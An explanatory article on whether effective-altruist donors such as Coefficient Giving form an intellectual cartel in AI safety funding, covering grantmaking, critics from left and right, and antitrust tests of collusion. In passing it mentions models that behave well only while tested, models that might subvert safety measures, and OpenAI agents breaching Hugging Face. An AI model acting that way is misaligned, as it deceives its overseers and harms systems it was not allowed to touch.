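# Is effective-altruist funding of AI safety an intellectual cartel?

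## Effective altruism, AI safety and their funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in Oxford around 2009, that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then to do it. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control. Some people take up one without the other, but a small group of donors with links to effective altruism pays for much of the AI safety work at non-profit organisations. Critics with very different politics accuse these donors, and the people they fund, of forming an intellectual cartel, meaning a closed bloc that keeps rival ideas from getting money or a hearing. Whether the critics are right depends partly on who the donors are, what they believe and how they hand out grants.

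### Why effective altruists worry about AI

Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. That question can lead to causes far from ordinary philanthropy. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists the movement's main causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work on the movement itself.

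AI got onto the list because of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If people count equally whenever they live, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because it also rules out all later generations, and even a tiny change in its probability matters a great deal. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, not counting their descendants. AI ends up near the top of the list when two more claims are added, that AI systems may come to surpass humans and may not do what their makers intend, and that hardly anyone else is paying for work on this.

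The least reliable input is the probability. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, is the fullest scholarly account of these donors and their grantees, and it stresses how little feedback donors get. (Campos founded an AI safety non-profit, so he writes partly as an insider.) Extinction happens at most once, and if it doesn't happen, nobody can say which grant helped. An environmental funder can measure water quality, but an AI safety funder has to rely on indirect indicators, and which ones seem sensible depends on the funder's existing views about how AI will develop. This matters to the cartel charge because a funder's prior opinions have more influence when results can't correct them.

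AI ethics is a different field from AI safety, with a largely separate research community. It studies the harms of AI systems in use, such as bias, surveillance and loss of rights. It grew out of computing ethics, philosophy, sociology and the study of science and technology, while AI safety has leaned towards technical questions, such as how to interpret what happens inside a model. A typical ethics problem is a hiring system that marks down women, and a typical safety problem is a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

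AI safety and AI ethics overlap. Campos and Schiff list privacy, manipulation, misinformation, independent auditing and lost jobs among the concerns that people in both fields may share. The two sides disagree mostly about priorities. Some ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as speculative, even pseudoscientific, and as a distraction from harms already under way. Some safety researchers answer that an existential catastrophe would be far worse than those harms. As a result, the safety community has built close ties with AI companies but has largely failed to form alliances with AI ethics researchers, who look like much more natural partners.

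### How the field grew up

Most of AI safety's early institutions were outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had concluded that AGI might wipe people out, and they began working to prevent that. The exception was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study existential risks of all kinds. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew heavily on ideas from both institutes and brought them to a wide audience.

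A subculture, the "rationalists", also grew up around MIRI. Its members met on a blog called LessWrong and tried to reason more carefully and quantitatively than other people do. Effective altruism increasingly overlapped with the rationalists through the 2010s. Links to industry go back just as far. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

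Large sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. Musk also joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in backing OpenAI, then wholly a non-profit. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, set up a programme on AI risk under Holden Karnofsky and quickly became the field's main grantmaker.

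Open Philanthropy's entry changed the field's outlook as well as its budget. MIRI's leading figures expected a sudden leap in AI abilities and thought it would be extremely hard to control the result. Karnofsky and two researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems were less intractable, so they considered experiments on existing systems worth doing. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's later disputes over strategy to this split. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, though it did not share MIRI's pessimism.

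AI safety had no degree courses and few recognised credentials, so funders backed online courses, research fellowships and independent researchers. Much of the work appeared on forums without formal peer review. Grantmakers therefore did some of the selection that admissions committees and journal editors do in other fields. That may have been unavoidable, but it gave a handful of people unusual influence over who became an AI safety researcher.

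The last big change followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Politicians began asking about AI risk, and funders who had mostly supported technical research shifted much of their attention to policy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a separate statement, from the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI safety has since become partly independent of the effective altruism movement that helped it grow. MacAskill describes it as a field with its own momentum and institutions, and reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruist ones on university campuses.

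### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Most of the money comes from the fortune Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Coefficient Giving served as "outsourced staff" for the couple, as its communications director puts it in *The story behind our new name*. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the name change to its growing work for other donors. It advises more than 20 of them on AI safety.

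The other funders are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. A panel of recommenders values competing proposals, and the fund combines their valuations using a formula. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants. After Musk's early gift, its major windfall was a 2021 donation of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum.

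The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes mostly small grants, often to individuals, such as a researcher who wants six months to try out an idea. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, so its money comes from those donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) welcomes Longview as an independent source of advice, while offering to connect new donors with Longview's funds.

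These fortunes have separate origins but may be exposed to the same risks. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies.

What they buy is fairly varied:

- Research groups. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means safety measures that hold even if a model tries to subvert them. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.
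- Training programmes. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.
- Think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers.
- Evaluators, who measure what AI systems can do. Percy Liang at Stanford University created Cybench, a test of hacking ability that developers use before releasing models.
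- Media. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters who cover AI.

### How a grant is made

Most grants at Coefficient Giving start when a member of staff, called a grant investigator or programme officer, spots a promising person or group and gets in touch, rather than with an application. The organisation does hold open calls, such as *Project Tailwind*, which invited founders in 2026 to launch new AI safety initiatives. But these are the exception, so a group that no investigator has heard of starts at a disadvantage.

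According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator first writes up a grant idea for senior colleagues and, if they agree, studies it in depth. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grant candidate's time. The investigator then submits a fuller case to a manager and the senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. The organisation then formally recommends the grant to the body that will pay it, such as Good Ventures, which makes its own legal checks. More than 99.5% of grants that pass the leadership's review are paid. In practice, then, the investigator and a few senior staff decide which grants are made.

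On paper, the investigator has quite a lot of freedom. Under a rule that Open Philanthropy published in 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking, and could take more of the rest on trust. Outsiders may also have a say. Open Philanthropy told applicants to one programme that by default it would show their proposals to selected external advisers, and occasionally, with permission, to another funder. The donor can also rule grants out. Coefficient Giving concedes that Good Ventures sometimes passes over opportunities its advisers think outstanding, and gives some conservative groups working on AI policy as a likely example of a poor fit.

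Supervision is light once a grant is paid. Investigators commonly check in every six months, and most grantees owe no formal written reports. Scrutiny is greater at renewal, when staff investigate again and ask what the group has achieved. The most detailed public description, Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, covers a different programme but suggests the timetable. The standard grant there lasts two years, and staff aim to begin the renewal inquiry at least three months before it ends. If they decline to renew, they often provide a final year of funding, but they don't promise it.

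Losing one such grant is a nuisance for a university with many sources of income, but a six-person group with a two-year grant and no other large donor is never much more than two years from closing. Its director has to consider the funder's next decision when hiring, signing a lease or choosing a research agenda. A second funder makes the group much less dependent on that decision, and many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want no single source to supply more than a minority of their budget.

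### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of the people in this circle also helped to build the companies whose products worry them. Amodei and Christiano each led OpenAI's safety team at different times, before Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, a rival company, and Christiano to found a research non-profit. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Staff also move between the funders and the companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes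 leaving a senior research post at the funder to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, hired one of Coefficient Giving's staff to lead its work on disease. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that the two organisations compare notes, but also that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (TNW, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). People in the circle disagree about whether the companies do more good than harm, and still argue about an old $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up a dangerous race, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given safety concerns more influence there.

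## Who makes the accusation and what each version claims

The conservative Daily Caller has called effective altruism "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to the AFP story *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026). The complaint predates that phrase and began on the left.

### AI ethics and the left

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, made the best-known early version of the accusation in Wired in November 2022, a few weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In her essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argued that a handful of billionaires, including FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had used their money to shape the priorities of AI research. She argued that the resulting research harms marginalised people while its backers promise AI that will benefit everyone.

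The next year Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the donors' outlook TESCREAL. As Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)*, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their argument, billionaires who hold such views have given tens of billions of dollars to these causes, and the money has motivated much of the research on building AGI. Gebru's institute, DAIR, accuses the people building AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On this account AI safety is part of the push to build AGI. But the billionaires listed include Moskovitz, Tallinn and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who now funds political campaigns against AI regulation. Their ideas may have common origins, but grouping the three under one label doesn't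 show that they act together.

Torres has since concentrated on Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" and warns that its IPO will send billions of dollars to a movement Torres considers a dangerous cult.

In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis calls the movement a "self-selecting, insular subculture" around the tech industry. His main evidence is Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. Of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis finds this puzzling because the movement's own standards favour problems that are important, neglected and tractable. He argues that AI safety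 isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for it, and that it can hardly be neglected when investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. He concludes that the money mostly pays for a privileged community's conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

The point about neglect is weak because Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors hope to earn from selling AI, which is poor evidence of how much anyone spends on making it safe. The budget figures are more useful, but they sort grants by topic. Davis would need to know how many recipients already belonged to the movement to show that it funds itself, and he would need figures for more than one year to show that it *increasingly* does so.

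Other critics on this side complain only that AI safety crowds out better work, which can happen without any plot. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that AGI gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the same complaint by describing an imaginary country that left drones unregulated, ignored the aviation engineers who worry about collisions with passenger jets, and paid new graduates and bloggers to think about superintelligent dogs that fly drones at people. The analogy assumes its conclusion, though, because everyone agrees that the dogs are absurd, while whether loss of control over AI is absurd is in dispute.

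### Opponents of AI regulation

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, gave the right its most popular phrase for the accusation. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He put the cost at $1 billion, a figure he took from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped the field's funding. As evidence that the spending had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

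The poll can't show that donors' money shaped public opinion, because it compares only two countries, and China and the United States also differ in their media, politics and recent experience of technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to share the donors' fears.

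The conservative Bull Moose Project gave a much larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine* in spring 2026. In its summary, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, accuses effective altruist "megadonors" and the people behind Anthropic of building a political machine. He counts $5.9 billion spent, another $37.8 billion pledged, and over $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

About 86% of the $43 billion is therefore money that nobody has yet given. It comes largely from the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their shares, so the amount changes with the share price. Coefficient Giving's grants account for $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, and that organisation also funds global health and farm animal welfare. Yet Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, describes the whole sum as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". The summary gives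 the 99.8% as a share of the whole network's political giving, while the press release gives it as a share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post reported that the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, and applied the percentage only to the candidates. The same percentage is unlikely to be correct for all three sets of donations.

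*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, attacks the report by pointing out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Donald Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. It also compares the report to a conspiracy theorist's board of red string. The post doesn't recalculate the report's figures, so its objection gives readers a reason to check them but doesn't refute them.

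The attacks became much more frequent in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that drew 173 million views on X. Within days the US Department of War (the Pentagon) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Forlini reports. On 16 September an account with links to the department added that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to Mathur. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, has called the ideology "dangerous", and Pete Hegseth, its head, has accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. Hegseth was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time of the Bull Moose report. He had declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. His complaint seems to be more about a supplier that wouldn't accept his terms than about research funding.

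Private commentators were more specific. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety. He compared its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard, a small group that claims special insight and demands obedience. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt but described his resignation as part of a media strategy by "an organized ideological group". Part of Goertzel's evidence is that Coxon belonged to that group before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, but one would also expect this of somebody who took a job with misgivings and later acted on them.

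Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI safety experts to disinformation researchers, whom the foundation regards as partisan censors posing as neutral experts. One of its targets is METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) questions whether groups that warn about AI are independent of Anthropic.

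The fullest account of how the money might corrupt the field is a post on X by Bass (2026). Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and by Bass's figures they rose from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass describes Good Ventures as the main funder of the network around METR, and of groups such as the Tarbell Center that publicise AI risk. Bass argues that as Anthropic grows, there is more money both for warnings about AI and for the people who offer to check it, and that both groups need Anthropic to survive. Bass calls this a feedback loop inside an "ideological monoculture". If the funding is as Bass describes it, there is a real conflict of interest, because a foundation whose wealth depends on Anthropic is supporting those who assess Anthropic's products. But Bass also claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which doesn't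 follow, because Anthropic doesn't decide what Good Ventures does with its shares.

### Complaints from inside the field

People within effective altruism and AI safety have made milder versions of the charge. *Doing EA Better*, a long anonymous critique from 2023, complained of orthodoxy and too much deference to wealthy donors. *Capitalism, power and epistemology*, an essay on the movement's online forum, argues that effective altruists reason like investors from elite institutions in rich countries and so can't properly assess solutions outside capitalism. On this view, the movement's methods for ranking causes exclude some ideas from the start, even if no one deliberately rejects them.

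Complaints about manners are also common. One reader of an effective altruist blog, who donates to the movement's charities every year but won't identify as an effective altruist, describes "great intolerance of criticism" and a habit of shaming people who do less good than they could. This is a single anonymous comment, but the writer has no obvious wish to hurt the movement.

Even Coefficient Giving and many of its grantees would like the field to depend on it less. Insiders usually allege that researchers who hope for a grant will guess what the grantmaker wants to hear. That requires no agreement among donors, and it might happen even if the grantmaker would have welcomed ideas it didn't expect.

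### Servants or enemies of the AI companies

The critics disagree about what the network is for. When Politico reported in 2023 on a network of AI advisers in Washington, Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) concluded that the network's purpose was to create policies that favour Silicon Valley. Williams (2026) similarly complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Sacks and the Department of War make nearly the opposite objection, that the movement would hold American AI back.

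The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums) accuse "doomers" both of impeding progress and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means getting a government to write rules that suit the company it is supposed to regulate. Impeding progress and favouring Anthropic can be compatible, because a rich company can afford safety tests that would ruin a small rival, and so may gain from strict rules. But it wouldn't gain from a ban on its own product, so anyone who believes that the network serves Anthropic has to explain why parts of the network want to halt frontier AI altogether.

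Critics may be able to find evidence for each story because people in the network want different things. Some work at AI companies, while others campaign against those companies. That disagreement would also count against the claim that everyone in the network shares a single creed.

The critics also disagree about how competent effective altruists are. Davis describes a comfortable subculture that has achieved little with its spending, while Buzzetti sees an efficient operation that places its people in Senate offices and federal agencies. The versions agree only that a few donors matter a great deal and that the people they pay have much in common, which is a narrower claim than the rhetoric suggests.

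### The movement's answer

Effective altruists have mostly replied that they are misunderstood and that they disagree among themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "our ideas are just strange enough" for people to misread them. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, denied that the movement is a monolith and said members interpret their shared values differently. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson.

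The lack of a leader is a fair answer to the claim that the field has a command structure, but it has little bearing on whether the field depends on its funders. A donor who provides most of a field's funding can shape it without leading it.

Robinson also told eNCA's readers that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health has received much more money for many years. This claim and Jacobin's apparently conflicting figures can both be right, because Davis counts one funder's grants in one year, while Robinson describes the whole movement over a longer period. AI safety's share of the money hardly matters to the cartel charge, because a donor can dominate a small field with a minor part of its budget.

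Supporters have been blunter. *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a reply to a Post article about 80 effective altruist journalists "embedded" in newsrooms, asks why anyone should mind, given that some journalists are vegetarians or Mormons. That comparison leaves out part of the Post's complaint, which was that the Tarbell Center pays reporters' salaries and gets some of its funding from effective altruist foundations. The reply's better point is that the movement's two founders disagree about the danger, with MacAskill putting the chance that AI causes extinction at around 2% and Ord at around 10%.

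Coefficient Giving defends its influence more directly. Its chief executive told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that making guardrails for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy", because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. That is a reasonable case for private funders, but it is less comfortable because Semafor also describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects much of the new AI wealth to pass through it.

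### What the accusers stand to gain

Many of the loudest accusers have interests of their own. Sacks runs a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and has long argued for light regulation. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Leading the Future, the best-known super PAC against AI regulation, took $25 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The super PAC also funds Build American AI, and when that group's director told the New York Post that "doomers" don't care whether America loses the AI race, the Post didn't mention who funds his group.

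In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out how much of the September backlash came from such groups. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X by keyword, identified dozens of accounts that pushed the story, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had links to Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, the White House or two other political groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

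This is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome amplified the attack, but weaker evidence of a plot. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the story, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry links. Accounts may also post the same thing in the same week because they saw the same news. Johnston has a side too, since he writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies.

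Later evidence of payment is more direct. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most didn't disclose it. One post with a disclosure named Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, which doesn't have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*

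The safety side also spends heavily and sometimes hides its donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. For the 2026 midterms, Gage counts $44.4 million from super PACs that wanted safeguards or were otherwise hostile to the industry, and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Leading the Future's main super PAC discloses all its donors, and urges the safety groups to be more open about theirs.

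None of this settles whether the original charge is true. Sacks would profit from weaker rules whether or not a few donors dominate AI safety, and grant records can show whether they do. His motive is a reason to look for what he may have left out, especially where his word is the only evidence, but it can't make a correct figure wrong. The same applies to the safety researchers. If a funder's interests were enough to refute an argument, both the researchers and their accusers would be refuted without anyone examining their claims about AI.

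### The charge as one argument

Hardly any of the critics states the whole case, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. A few donors supply most of the money for AI safety.
2. The people they fund hold the same views.
3. Donors and recipients act in concert.
4. They penalise dissenters and outsiders, or starve them of funds.

The conclusion is that the field's findings reflect its funders' creed and not the evidence.

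Testing the first premise requires comparing the donors' money with the field's total funding. Sacks's $1 billion and Davis's $490 million are dollar amounts, not shares of that total. The answer may depend heavily on whether the total includes only philanthropic grants or also company and government spending on safety. The total must exclude pledges that haven't been paid.

To support the second premise, a critic would have to show that funded researchers agree with each other more than equally knowledgeable people who don't take the money. The agreement would have to be on questions that divide informed people, such as how likely a catastrophe is, whether to pause development and whether working at Anthropic helps. Agreement that AI is dangerous isn't enough, because people who think otherwise seldom enter the field.

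Similar behaviour is not enough to establish the third version, because two funders who read the same papers and attend the same conferences will often back the same group without arranging it. Adelstein replied to Sacks that Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate organisations with a common vocabulary, which falls short of coordination. Evidence of coordination would be a joint decision, or an understanding that one funder won't support what another has refused.

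The fourth premise is probably the hardest to test. Buzzetti asserts that effective altruist groups "blocked the hiring of Republicans", but he names no case in his press release. A funder may turn down a critic because of the criticism or because the proposal is weak, and outsiders rarely see the file. Most grants at Coefficient Giving begin when staff approach someone, so many people whom the funder overlooks never receive a refusal that anyone could count. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative groups comes closest to an admission, though it concerns political fit rather than opinions about AI.

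Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not yet follow, because a closed group with a shared creed can still be right. The critic would also have to show that researchers with other funders reach different results from the same evidence. That is easier for some findings than for others. Anyone with access to an AI model can retest whether it can break into a server, whoever paid for the first test, but there is no similar way to check an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction.

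## What a cartel is and five tests for an intellectual one

A cartel is a group of independent suppliers or buyers who agree to limit competition among themselves and enforce the agreement. Members usually agree to fix a price, or to produce less so that the price rises. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) takes an example from the European Commission's ruling on vitamin makers. When customers of the German firm BASF resisted a price increase, its Swiss rival Roche announced an increase too, so the customers could no longer get a better deal by threatening to switch to Roche.

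This is an offence because of the agreement. Under American law, a firm acting alone can usually charge as much as it likes, but if it agrees on the same price with its competitors, its executives may go to prison.

### Why cartels need policing

Suppose six firms each sell 100 units of a product that costs $6 to make, and agree to charge $10. Each earns a profit of $400. If one of them secretly drops its price to $9 and wins 50 extra orders, it earns $450. But if the others find out and match the price, the extra orders disappear and each firm earns $300. Each firm wants the agreement to hold but is also tempted to break it.

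In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that because of this temptation, every cartel needs a way to catch cheats. A secret price cut stops being worthwhile once other members notice it, because they can match it. But secret cuts are hard to detect, because cheats deny them and customers sometimes invent offers to get a better one. Members mostly have to infer cheating from customers moving to a rival, and some customers move for unrelated reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 could just be unlucky, but bad luck would almost certainly not explain 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, when the player expected 300.

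Stigler also calculated the chance that rivals discover secret discounts. If each discounted sale has a 1% chance of being discovered, a firm that gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). With 1,000 customers, exposure is practically certain. Cheats therefore prefer to offer discounts to a few large buyers. Cartels work best where public prices make discounts impossible to hide, as when a government opens sealed bids in front of all the bidders. Members can also remove the temptation to cheat by fixing each firm's share of the market or by assigning each customer to one seller.

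Outsiders are the other threat to a cartel, because high prices attract new firms. Some cartels have kept prices up for years, then faded away as competitors arrived. Members may respond with a boycott. *Illegal Business Practices*, an archived guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, mentions a group of physicians charged with using a boycott to keep out a managed care organisation, a kind of health insurer that controls costs.

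Stigler warned that the record of known cartels is biased, because cartels that collapse are more likely to be discovered than those that succeed. A lack of scandal is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it seems.

### Agreement and acting alike

Two petrol stations on opposite corners will often charge the same price even if their owners never speak. Each owner can see the other's sign and knows that the other will quickly match a price cut. American courts call this "conscious parallelism", and it is legal. Page points out in *Communication and Concerted Action* that the same rule covers firms that refuse to deal with the same customer. That case is closer to several funders turning down the same applicant.

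Conspirators seldom put their agreement in writing, so plaintiffs usually have to prove it indirectly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) describes two steps. The plaintiff first shows that the firms behaved alike, and then presents "plus factors", facts suggesting that they did so by agreement rather than by separate decisions. The most important plus factor is conduct that makes sense for one firm only if the others have agreed to do the same. For example, if a firm with spare capacity turns away profitable orders, this suggests that it expects its rivals to turn them away too. Other plus factors include regular opportunities to communicate, unusually high profits, and contrived excuses for suspicious conduct.

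When the city of Tuscaloosa sued chemical suppliers, an appeal court examined the suppliers' contracts with towns in Alabama. The suppliers had raised prices while keeping the same customers year after year. The court thought this extremely unlikely unless the suppliers were communicating with each other, because towns that invite competing bids should switch suppliers at least sometimes.

An agreement needn't be formal. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that it was enough for film distributors to know of a proposed joint plan and take part in it. But in 2007 it held that a lawsuit can't go ahead on "parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy". An accusation against AI safety's funders that rests only on a map of who funds whom would fail by that standard.

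Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts list plus factors without ranking them, and propose using probability to do so. A fact is strong evidence of agreement if it is common among cartels and rare among firms that act alone. Regular meetings are weak evidence because they are common in both groups, while unexplained payments between rivals would be much stronger evidence. Leslie (2023) stresses in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation* that plaintiffs must prove the agreement but don't need any particular plus factor to do it.

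### From prices to ideas

By analogy, an intellectual cartel is a set of funders, organisations or scholars who act by agreement to deny rival ideas money, posts or a hearing, and who penalise members that break the agreement. Its funders would be the buyers, and research would be the product. They would fix the range of ideas that get funded, as an ordinary cartel fixes a price. Output would fall in that fewer projects from rival schools would go ahead. A member who broke the agreement might lose grants or invitations, and newcomers might need a credential that only the group's own training programmes provide.

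The parties to an intellectual cartel have to be independent, as in a commercial one. Coefficient Giving recommends grants and Good Ventures pays for them, so a joint decision by those two is one funder's decision. Collusion would have to involve a funder with separate money, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The analogy is weakest on motive. Sellers join a cartel to make money, but a donor doesn't get richer when there is less research. A donor also takes no business from the others by funding an applicant they refused, so donors have little reason to cheat, and their agreement could last without much policing. Any penalties would probably fall on grantees and staff, whose incomes are at stake.

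A group with good intentions can still be a cartel. Easterly's *The Cartel of Good Intentions* (2002) applied the idea to foreign aid agencies, which also give money away. He described their staff as hardworking and dedicated, and blamed bad incentives for the agencies' cartel-like behavior.

A second difficulty is that donors are entitled to choose whom they fund. The FTC quotes a Supreme Court ruling that protects a private trader's "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". A foundation that pays only for malaria nets isn't suppressing cancer research. But the FTC also warns that an agreement among competitors not to deal with somebody may be an illegal boycott, especially if they have market power together. If the same distinction holds for ideas, one donor who refuses to fund a critic may be petty or unwise, but a cartel requires an agreement between at least two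 donors.

Some cooperation is also useful. Two foundations that divide up topics may save applicants a second round of paperwork and fund more work with the same money, whereas sellers who divide up customers take away the customers' bargaining power. Dividing up topics does harm mainly if an applicant whom one foundation rejects can no longer try the other.

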